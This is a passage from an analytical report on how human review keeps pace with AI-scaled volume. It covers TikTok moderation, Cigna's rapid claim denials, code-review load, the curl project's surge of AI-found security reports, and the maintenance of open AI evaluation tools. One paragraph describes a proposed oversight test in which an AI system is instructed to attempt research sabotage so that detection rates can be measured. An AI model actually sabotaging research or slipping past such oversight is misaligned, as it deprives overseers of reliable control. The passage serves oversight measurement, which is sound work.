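What counts as a decision matters just as much. TikTok filed 646 million statements of reasons in the eight months of 2024 that Tessa and colleagues studied. At that rate, and with the 6,354 moderators of the time, the same calculation gives about 94 decisions an hour. This ratio isn't comparable with the 2026 one, because the 2024 figure counts every statement TikTok filed, whatever the measure taken, while the 2026 figure counts only removed uploads. Comparing them would suggest that TikTok cut the load on its moderators by almost two thirds while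 cutting their number by 41 percent.

The share of removals that any person examines, before or after the event, is

0.059 + 0.941 × a

where a is the share of automated removals that somebody looks at later, because a user complains or because the platform does a spot check. If a is 5 percent, people examine about 10.6 percent of all removals. If it is 1 percent, they examine 6.8 percent. TikTok's removal figures don't determine a, so these values are only illustrations.

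### Complaints and reversals

An automated removal reaches a human reviewer mainly when a user complains. The DSA requires platforms to offer an internal complaint procedure and doesn't let them decide these complaints by software alone. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million decisions this way since the law took effect, and platforms reversed about 50 million of them (30 percent).

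A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute-settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. If internal complaints arrive at a fairly even rate, fewer than one in ten thousand reaches one of these bodies.

Users mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, so these reversal rates don't mean that platforms get a third to a half of all their decisions wrong. TikTok reported a much better figure for its automated decisions in the second half of 2025, saying that 97.6 percent were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. The two kinds of figure can both be true. If users contest 5 percent of removals and win 30 percent of those complaints, the platform reverses only 1.5 percent of its removals.

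The 97.6 percent figure is hard to use without knowing who confirmed the decisions and how TikTok picked the cases. If a decision counts as correct unless someone successfully challenges it, the system looks more accurate every time a user gives up. Even if only 2.4 percent of the 97.9 million automated removals in the first half of 2026 were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads.

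### When a person signs but hardly looks

TikTok doesn't claim that a person reviewed its automated removals, but the American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign its automated denials. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

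Cigna said the system uses no AI and simply matches codes to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. A court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors had worked or how many of the denials were wrong.

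If Cigna's list of accepted tests was sound, a doctor who read each file would seldom have changed the result, and those 100 hours would have been best spent checking the list. But a patient who receives a denial signed by a doctor will assume the doctor considered the case, and at 1.2 seconds per claim that is misleading even when the denial is correct.

Neither example measures how the quality of review changes when time runs short. The best evidence on that is the patent research that Naito cites. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners at the US patent office through a series of promotions. The office cuts examiners' hours per application with each promotion, on the theory that experienced people work faster. After these cuts, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones.

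The study compares the same examiners before and after promotion, so its result can't simply reflect a tendency of the office to promote lenient people. Promotion changes other things besides hours, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work, but greater experience should make an examiner's search better, not worse, so time pressure is the most natural explanation. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to content moderation, where a case takes minutes instead of many hours, but the direction of the error might. An examiner has to find grounds to reject an application, so a hurried one tends to grant it. Similarly, a hurried moderator or claims doctor will probably accept what the software proposes.

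### Twice the code for each reviewer

Software companies have more detailed records of what reviewers do when their workload jumps. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI tools should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

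The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
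| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, even though the share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. About 1.7 times as many received a written comment, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have just clicked "approve" on the rest.

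He and colleagues found no sign of the decline in code quality that the patent study would lead one to expect. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the problems that people no longer did, or perhaps the silent approvals had never caught many. The measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The evidence still counts against a sudden drop in quality.

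This was one company that was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed one. That gap disappears when every contributor gets equal weight, so it may come from a few prolific people. For contributors classed as running fleets of AI agents, the human review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to 40 percent among projects that stayed active.

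### The oversight gap

The same hours of review can give much less protection when the work needs more checking. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose directly measuring the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but its definitions apply more widely. It distinguishes the oversight a process gets from oversight capacity, because an organisation may have the staff and tools to check something and still decide not to, for instance to save money.

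Chan and colleagues track whether the need for oversight is rising or falling. They leave its absolute level open and don't offer a single number for the gap, because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. One of their measures is the share of AI outputs found to have defects, grouped by the kind of review each output received, with the severity of the defects recorded. A company with these figures could see whether careful human review catches more defects than a quick look or no review. If TikTok published separate error rates for removals that people had checked and removals that they hadn't, outsiders could learn far more than they can from the number of moderators.

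Chan and colleagues point out that the measure depends on somebody finding the defects. An organisation that stops looking will record fewer. Another of their measures avoids this problem. An AI system is instructed to try to sabotage research in a controlled test, and the company reports what share of the attempts its oversight catches. This gives a true detection rate, but only for the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of.

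### Review needed for a fixed reliability

One can also set a required quality for the result and measure how much human review it takes to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that answer questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers then looked for the rule that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while making the final answers reliable enough, and tested that rule on cases they had set aside.

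Two of the 16 systems were almost equally accurate alone, with GPT-5.4 right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, a clinician had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. The rule depends on stated confidence, so an agent that reports low confidence mainly when it is wrong needs less supervision than one that reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

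Both figures are surprisingly high. A clinician who never made a mistake could lift GPT-5.4 from 72.8 to 76 percent by reviewing about 12 percent of cases picked at random, since 27.2 percent of those would be errors. The rest of the review is presumably needed to allow for clinicians' own mistakes and to show that the result wasn't luck. The 39.2 percent figure therefore depends partly on the reviewers the test assumed, and a hospital with better or worse clinicians would get a different figure from the same software.

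### Which decisions need a person

These results explain much of what is wrong with simply dividing decisions by hours. Thirty-five removals per moderator-hour could describe a team that checks posts at random or one that checks the posts where the software is least certain, and the second team will usually correct more errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out which items people should review when software gives each one a probability of breaking the rules. If the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, with a fixed number of reviews and reviewers who make no mistakes, people should take the items closest to 50 percent. If some errors matter more than others, they should prioritize differently, and a post with a 10 percent chance of being a credible threat may deserve attention sooner than one with a 50 percent chance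 of being spam.

The ratio also gives every decision equal weight, whatever is at stake. The database records one statement for a deleted spam comment and one for the suspension of an account that somebody depends on for income. A platform could give every suspension an hour of human review and spam none, and its average would still be very low. Another could spread its moderators' time evenly across all decisions and have the same average while doing far more harm.

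Whether a mistake can be undone matters as well. A platform can restore a holiday video a week late with little harm to anyone, so it can reasonably let software decide first and have people hear the complaints. A post about an election may be useless if it is restored a week late. Complaints also correct mistakes only if users notice the decision, know about the procedure and have the patience to use it. Cigna could pay a wrongly denied claim later, but only if the patient challenged the bill.

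Finally, people can learn how well a system works without reviewing most of what it does. Suppose the true error rate of TikTok's automated removals is 2.4 percent. To estimate it to within 0.3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, reviewers need a random sample of about 10,000 removals. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,700 hours, or two people for half a year. The sample would be practically the same size for a platform ten times as large, so this kind of oversight can keep up with almost any volume of decisions.

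A separate, equally precise estimate for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 50 people. A sample of 10,000 would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 removals, which may be the kind that ruins somebody's business. Reviewing a sample also corrects only the mistakes in it, so the other two million or so users would still have to complain. A larger obstacle is that the public database doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can draw such a sample from it. That leaves the work to the platforms, regulators who demand the material, and researchers to whom the DSA promises access.

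## The curl project and the flood of AI-found security reports

TikTok decides how many moderators it hires and which posts they check. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have less control over their workload, because anyone can send them a report of a security flaw. curl is not an AI system, but its maintainers have described, almost week by week, what happens to a small group of experts when AI makes it easy to take up their time.

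### Thirty billion copies and seven reviewers

curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who leads the project, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). The licence lets anyone use the code for free, and a new copy takes nothing away from existing users, so the code is a public good. No company or umbrella organisation owns the project. Some companies buy support contracts, which allow Stenberg and a few others to work on it full time.

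The time of people who check security reports is rival. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes curl's security team as seven experienced maintainers who were getting three or four reports a week in September 2025. Someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then worked out whether the claim was true and whether the problem was a security flaw or an ordinary bug, which could take hours or days. If the flaw was real, they also agreed on its severity with the reporter, wrote a fix, traced which versions it affected and published an advisory. Each confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of security flaws.

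Since the team accepted reports from anyone, including people who used pseudonyms, its attention was a commons.

### From invented flaws to real ones

In 2025, the main problem was the number of false reports. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one that attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist, included a crash that did not happen, and quoted a made-up debugging session. The share of reports that the team confirmed as security flaws fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. The team confirmed one of the nine reports that arrived in the last full week of December. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 December 2025, some of the reports took substantial time to debunk.

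Rewards encouraged people to send them. The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside programme, paid for confirmed flaws in curl, so somebody interested only in money gained from sending a report whenever

q × B > c

where q is the chance that the team confirms the flaw, B is the reward and c is the cost of producing the report. With an invented reward of $1,000 and a 5 percent chance of success, the left side is $50. That doesn't pay for two days of reading code, but it easily pays for ten minutes with a chatbot. Nobody paid for the hours that the team spent on the other 95 percent of reports.

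curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports fell. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) is careful about the cause, because the project had also moved its inbox from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Some reporters may simply not have found the new address, though his email of 12 February mentions that AI slop had already turned up there. The team soon regretted the move. GitHub sent confidential reports out by ordinary email and gave the team no way to publish the invalid ones or label them as slop. Reports went back to HackerOne on 1 March, without the rewards.

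The lull ended that month, and reports soon exceeded their old level.

| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | about 18 in two months |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| 14 May 2026 | 18 within 24 hours |
| Late May 2026 | more than one a day on average |
| Mid-October 2026 | about 10 a day, over one weekend and the days after it |

The 18 reports in May came on a public holiday. Stenberg explained in an email of 18 May that the team hurried to assess them because it did not know when the next such day would come. The October figure also comes from a surge, so it doesn't show the average for that month.

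The new reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in October that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. Ending the bounty may have put off people who sent junk for money. Better AI models probably explain more of the change, because other open-source projects went through something similar that spring, according to *Buggstormen* (2026), an article in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen.

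### Why better reports made more work

A security team's work doesn't necessarily get easier when people stop sending it nonsense, because, as Stenberg wrote in his slides, "Higher quality reports take more time". Reviewers can reject a false report at the first claim that fails. If the report is true, they have to understand the problem, decide how serious it is and respond to it.

The hardest decision is often whether a real mistake in the code is also a security flaw. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then withdrew it the same afternoon because he had decided it was "just a bug", as he wrote in an email on 18 April. He says AI models and human reporters are both bad at making this distinction.

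The team's workload can be written as

W = V × (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

where V is the number of reports, r is the share that identify a real problem of any kind, a is the hours that such a report takes, and b is the hours that any other report takes. Stenberg's figures for 2026 imply that r was above 54 percent, since about 43 percent of reports described ordinary bugs and more than 11 percent described security flaws. Suppose that r was 20 percent the year before, that a real problem takes eight hours and that a false one takes two. (These three numbers are invented.) The average report then takes 5.2 hours instead of 3.2, and doubling the number of reports more than triples the work. Ten reports a day would take 52 hours, or a full working day for all seven people, weekends included.

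Nobody has published how many hours the team spends assessing reports. Stenberg's remark is the judgement of one very experienced person, and he had already said in 2025 that assessment could take days. The number of reports had doubled by May, which would have strained the team even if each report had taken no longer than before. AI has also made part of the job easier, because reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be difficult to produce. Better reports didn't end the congestion, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the extra time per report and how much from the number of reports.

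A batch from November shows how accurate reports can still overload a team. curl had signed up for a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for flaws. On 5 November, the service sent a single email that claimed 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
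| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found something worth fixing in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 percent, a far better rate than the updated sepsis model's. But the team had still not dealt with eleven of the bugs when Stenberg wrote, and he remarks that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it described. In an earlier audit, a security engineer working in cooperation with OpenAI spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. Stenberg's email of 12 June counted one of them as a confirmed flaw.

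Most of these reports are correct and new but unimportant, whereas most of the hospital alerts were wrong or told staff nothing new. More accurate AI tools won't reduce this overload much unless they also get better at judging which problems matter.

The team can't safely ignore these reports either. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher used the same service to report a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was the first curl flaw since 2023 that the team rated high severity. The team confirmed it within hours and released the fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. The volume of reports had not kept the team from spotting the one that mattered most, which suggests that triage by severity still worked.

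Before the summer, security reports had crowded out work on new features and the review of other people's code. Stenberg, who was used to working 50 hours a week, was working longer than ever. In May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

### What the rule changes did

The curl project tried several ways of rationing its attention in 2026. They fit five categories: price, exclusion, club, quota and opening to more contributors.

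| Rule change | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty ended, late January | Price | Fewer reports in February, more than ever by May |
| No reports accepted, 1 July to 3 August | Exclusion | Almost none during the closure, about ten a day at one point in October |
| Paying support customers exempt from the closure | Club | No new customers |
| Two open code proposals per contributor, October | Quota | Fewer proposals open at once per person; effect on workload not yet known |
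| Minor flaws handled in public from 26 October | Opening to more contributors | Same work per report; little sign yet that outsiders have taken much of it over |

Ending the bounty removed the payment for reporting a flaw, but sending a report was still free. People who wanted credit for a discovery, or who wanted to show off a new AI tool, had as much reason to send one as before. Naito's proposal to charge for reviewers' time would go further, but a fee might also drive away someone who has found a serious flaw and is doing curl a favour by reporting it.

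The July closure was the most drastic change. Stenberg announced it in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), and by his account it worked well for the maintainers, who rested, reviewed waiting code and improved the documentation. Only one person tried to get around the closure, by emailing Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the message. The next release came out two weeks late. The drawback for users was less visible. For a month, anyone without a support contract who found a serious flaw had nobody at the project to tell. No emergency came to light, though Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. The October surge shows that the closure did not solve the underlying problem.

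The inbox is a commons partly by choice. The team could easily shut people out, but it keeps the inbox open because it feels responsible for its users, wants to protect curl's reputation and has contracts with paying customers. The CVE system also limits the team's freedom. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

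Companies that depended on curl could have bought a support contract to keep their access in July, and none did. Stenberg concludes that they weren't worried, but they may also have been free riding. When the team fixes a problem for one customer, the fix goes into the public code and every other company gets it for free. A contract therefore gets the customer earlier attention to its own problems, but very little safety that other companies don't also get. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single month without an emergency.

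The quota now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. In his email of 24 October, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month, some of them from people who did not seem to understand what their AI agent had written. The rule applies whether or not people use AI, so the team doesn't have to guess who did. It doesn't limit the number of contributors, and somebody with several accounts could get around it.

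The curl team now discusses low and medium severity flaws on GitHub, where anyone can read and comment, in the hope that more people will share the work. It still keeps high and critical flaws secret until it has a fix. *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) asks outsiders to comment on reports and challenge the team's verdicts. Stenberg admits that each report takes no less work and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He also points out that researchers with AI tools already search every published fix for mistakes, and would be more useful if they did so before the release.

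There is little evidence yet that outsiders have taken over much of the work. When the 45 claims arrived in November, the maintainers assessed all of them themselves within days, and Stenberg ended his account by asking readers to propose fixes and help review advisories. The policy was then only a month old, but its effect may always be limited, because someone who knows the code deeply still has to decide which of the outsiders' comments are right.

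Another change fits none of the five kinds. The team has raised the threshold for a low-severity flaw and now treats more improbable problems as ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug still needs fixing, but it doesn't need an advisory or a CVE number, and users don't have to react to it. The change reduces the hours spent per report but not the number of reports. It also makes curl's statistics harder to compare over time, since the five confirmations out of 45 partly reflect the stricter standard.

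Even with that standard, the total for 2026 is high. The team had confirmed 81 flaws by mid-November, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026). Nearly all were minor, but users are safer now that the team knows about them.

### Linux and other large projects

curl has an unusually small team for its importance, so one might think that bigger projects would cope better. Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers, has far more developers. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, complained in spring 2026 about a traffic jam of AI-found bug reports, many of them about bugs that somebody had already reported or even fixed. As Elektroniktidningen quotes him, anyone who finds a bug with an AI tool should assume that somebody else has found it too, and should write a fix to add some value.

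Duplicates naturally arise when many people run the same few models on the same code. They resemble the repeated reminders in New York clinics, except that a reviewer may have to study two differently worded reports before noticing that they describe the same flaw. Keeping reports private leads to more duplicates because people can't check whether a flaw has already been reported. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a personal blog post, says the kernel developers responded by making their reporting channel public. The post is weaker evidence than curl's own records, but the remedy it describes is similar to curl's.

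Having more contributors does not seem to protect a project. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that close to a third of proposed code changes were low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. The largest projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. The people making these estimates may be tired of the subject, and the survey question combines bad code with AI-written code, which may be good. The question also covers code changes rather than security reports. The quality of code changes is still uneven at curl too.

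Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that AI slop was hitting the most popular projects first, and that maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. Popular projects may be hit first because a flaw in well-known software earns its finder more credit. Demand for reviewers' attention can therefore grow faster than a project recruits reviewers.

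Stenberg's slides list 27 other projects under the heading of overload, including Linux, Firefox, Python and Wireshark. The list is open-ended, so OpenSSL, an encryption library that curl often relies on, may also be overloaded even though it isn't listed. If curl is any guide, projects that still pay for reports would get only brief relief by stopping, because AI has made real flaws so easy to find.

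The flood of reports could end by itself. Elektroniktidningen guesses that reports will drop once AI has cleared existing code of the kinds of bug it is good at finding. Stenberg also expects reports to slow eventually, and he notes that new findings tend to be less serious, which would fit with the serious flaws running out. But each better model may find problems that the previous one missed, curl has an almost infinite number of combinations of options to test, and programmers keep writing new code. By October, the reports to curl showed no sign of slowing.

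### Money, shared teams and finished fixes

The burden falls on maintainers because checking possible flaws takes much more work than finding them. GitHub made the general point in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026): "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not including any fixes. The half hour is the company's own assumption, and the company has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive.

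A study by the security company Forescout measured the hours involved and supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and validation took about 80 more. The researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidate flaws. Validation therefore took about 15 minutes per candidate, or 48 minutes per confirmed flaw, not counting the time needed to fix it.

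One response is to pay for more reviewers. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million for open-source security, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, welcomed the help but said grants alone would not solve the problem. Even with more money, people need time to learn a project well enough to judge its flaws. Stenberg still wants more companies to pay so that curl can hire developers, but he wrote in May that it was already a little late for short-term help.

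Another response is to merge the reports before they reach maintainers. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, launched Akrites in June with the same companies and about a dozen others, including banks and telecoms firms. Its members contribute engineers or money to a shared response team with a single process for handling flaws. If five companies find the same flaw, maintainers should get one confirmed report and a tested fix. The team sends fixes to the original project on the maintainers' terms, so all its users benefit, including companies that contributed nothing. The fixes are a public good, while the confidential work before their release has some features of a club good.

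Akrites will also maintain important software that nobody else looks after. David Wheeler stressed on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that it will do this only where there is no active maintainer, which should reassure projects like curl that fear losing control. In the same discussion, Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate an existing channel through which Linux distributors learn of flaws early, though a reply disputed this. A second coordinator could add to the confusion that Akrites was founded to reduce. The launch announcement describes only plans and commitments, so we can't tell from it whether maintainers will get fewer reports.

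GitHub and Microsoft have tried doing the checking themselves. A GitHub blog post of 17 November, "Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes," describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports (coincidentally the same number as Forescout's). Even if "thousands" meant only two thousand, no more than one finding in twenty became a report. The organisations that ran the scan also did the sorting, which an economist would favour because they can then take that work into account when deciding whether to run another scan. The number of reports doesn't show how many hours the sorting took or how much time it saved the maintainers.

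Fixes need review too. In an interview for Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, an executive at GitHub, which sells AI tools that write fixes, warned customers not to just turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. Some of the fixes in curl's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read the long report and write the fix. Maintainers also have to keep any fix they accept working for years after the person who found the flaw has moved on.

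## Who maintains the open tools used to test AI

Like curl, much of the software for testing AI models is free and open source, and depends on small teams. When curl breaks, a download fails and somebody complains, but a broken AI test usually still produces a score, so the companies and governments that rely on it may not notice.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as 500 programming tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation harness is the software that gives the problems to a model, collects the answers and computes the score. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes the three parts of Inspect, the harness made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The task holds the problems, the solver is the system that answers them, and the scorer checks whether each answer is right. Because the parts are separate, people can run one benchmark on many models without rewriting it. An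 audit tool is anything that helps people investigate an AI system, including harnesses, checklists, databases of AI accidents and programs that record what a platform shows its users.

### EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, has developed its evaluation harness since 2020. OpenAI had published test results for its GPT-3 model without the code that produced them, so EleutherAI wrote its own code to test its models on the same tasks. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Harness is setting the benchmark for auditing large language models* (2023), before the harness existed, researchers who wanted to run several benchmarks had to convert each one by hand. The software's download page, EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, lists the software's users as including NVIDIA, Cohere, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models and hundreds of research papers.

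EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, but most of its projects have nothing to do with the harness. The release notes for version 0.4.8 thank contributors on behalf of a team of two. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval*, an index of software projects, counted 628 open issues on 1 September 2025, a figure that includes proposed code changes. If each took two hours, two people working full-time would need almost four months to clear them, assuming that nobody sent any more. (The two hours are invented, and some of the items may be old requests that nobody still cares about.)

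The funding comes from companies and foundations. The Decoder listed Stability AI, Hugging Face and two cloud-computing firms among EleutherAI's funders in 2023. Mozilla gave the harness an award that year, mainly to build a new test of summaries in ten languages. The work was useful, but it also gave the maintainers another benchmark to look after.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

AISI released Inspect, an open framework for testing AI, in May 2024. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits outside contributors with helping Inspect develop quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed code, and Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is also a founder of Meridian Labs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR,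 a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, built its testing platform on Inspect.

Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made benchmarks for Inspect. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, maintains it under contract to AISI. METR, the American research institute RAND and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also use it. According to *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia's funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia had asked AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 to 3 full-time staff. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000, and budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax cut the capacity to 1.2 full-time staff. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most bug reports and code proposals within three days. It expected to have fewer than 45 hours.

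| | EleutherAI's harness | Inspect | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Companies and foundations | UK government | UK government contract and private grants |
| Maintainers | Two named in release notes | Two listed for the package | 1.2 full-time equivalents before the appeal |
| Open issues | 628 (1 September 2025) | 75 (about September 2025) | No count, but a shortfall of at least 23 engineering hours |

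The figures for Inspect come from Ecosyste.ms and from Socket, a software-security company. The two listed maintainers are probably the people who can publish a new version, so the count is weak evidence of how many people work on Inspect.

Arcadia asked for $50,000 and received it from private donors within its field. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 of the money he distributes as a grant-maker and wrote that a large funder should take over. With the donations, Arcadia expected to have about £90,000 to cover three full-time staff for three months, or about £360,000 a year. Suppose twenty organisations each gain £30,000 a year from a well-kept collection. Together they gain £600,000, but none of them would pay £360,000 for it alone. This is the usual free-rider problem with a public good, even though the sum is small by the AI industry's standards.

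### Why free code is expensive to look after

In her 2020 book *Working in Public*, Nadia Eghbal, a writer who has studied open-source developers, treats open-source code as a public good and its maintainers' attention as a commons that users can exhaust. Copying a program takes nothing from its maintainers, whether it has a thousand users or a million, but every question, bug report and proposed change takes some of their attention.

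Eghbal calls a contribution extractive if the work of reviewing it outweighs its benefit to the project. Even correct, well-meant code can be extractive if someone has to spend a day reviewing it and years maintaining it. She proposes keeping the code open while limiting contributors' access to its maintainers, much as curl now limits how many proposals each contributor can have open. She also warns against judging a project by its number of contributors, because many popular projects depend on one or a few people, while others contribute once and leave. She compares these projects to stadiums, where a few people perform for a large crowd.

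The Linux Foundation survey from the previous section fits her account. Maintainers of large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality, according to Help Net Security. AI makes it easier for newcomers to join, but more maintainers say newcomers need extra mentoring than say they need less. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help check contributions. About a quarter have no specific check for AI-assisted code, which would be a concern in a tool used to test AI. The survey covers open-source software in general, so it can't show whether testing tools are better or worse off.

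Eghbal's argument needs one addition for evaluation tools, which is that the free code becomes more valuable as more researchers use it. Each user of a shared harness has more published scores to compare with their own, although additional users also add to the maintainers' queue. This also gives developers a reason not to start a rival version. The licence allows anyone to copy the harness and develop it separately, but if the two versions scored answers differently, researchers would lose much of the benefit of a common tool.

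### What AI adds to the upkeep

Maintaining a harness involves work that most software doesn't need. Model makers keep changing how other programs connect to their models, and version 0.4.10 of EleutherAI's harness repaired several connections, including one to Anthropic's models. Many models also now write out long reasoning before they answer, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* describes a new setting that removes this reasoning before scoring. Without it, a scorer that looks for a number might take one from the reasoning and mark a correct answer wrong.

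A benchmark's questions and answers can also end up in a model's training data, which lets the model recall the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. Anyone can copy a benchmark without leaving less for others, but publishing it gradually destroys its value as a test. Some researchers therefore keep their questions private, which makes the benchmark a club good. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that outsiders have no standard way to run such private tests, so the maintainers of Inspect Evals struggle to get results on them.

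Then there are ordinary mistakes. Abbas and colleagues found that the original code for a benchmark is often buggy and that its authors often leave out details needed to reproduce their results. When volunteers add a benchmark to Inspect Evals, they run a model on it and check that the score is within 5 percent of the published one. To save money, they often use only a random sample of the questions, spending at most $100. The standard error of a score on n questions is

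√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the model's true accuracy. With an accuracy of 70 percent and 100 questions, it is about 4.6 percentage points. If the 5 percent means percentage points and the published score is exact, a perfect copy of the benchmark would fail the check more than a quarter of the time. A faulty copy that lowers the score by five points would pass about half the time. Reducing the 95 percent margin of error to five points would take about 320 questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are noisy and can miss rare cases, and they have to repeat the manual tests whenever somebody updates a benchmark.

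Fixing a benchmark also means that scores from before and after the fix are no longer comparable. EleutherAI gives a task a new version number when it changes, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, but this helps only if people report the number with the score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording the context needed to interpret a score, and a shared database of results. The database would also save organisations from paying to rerun the same test, but somebody would have to maintain it.

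### Benchmarks that failed inspection

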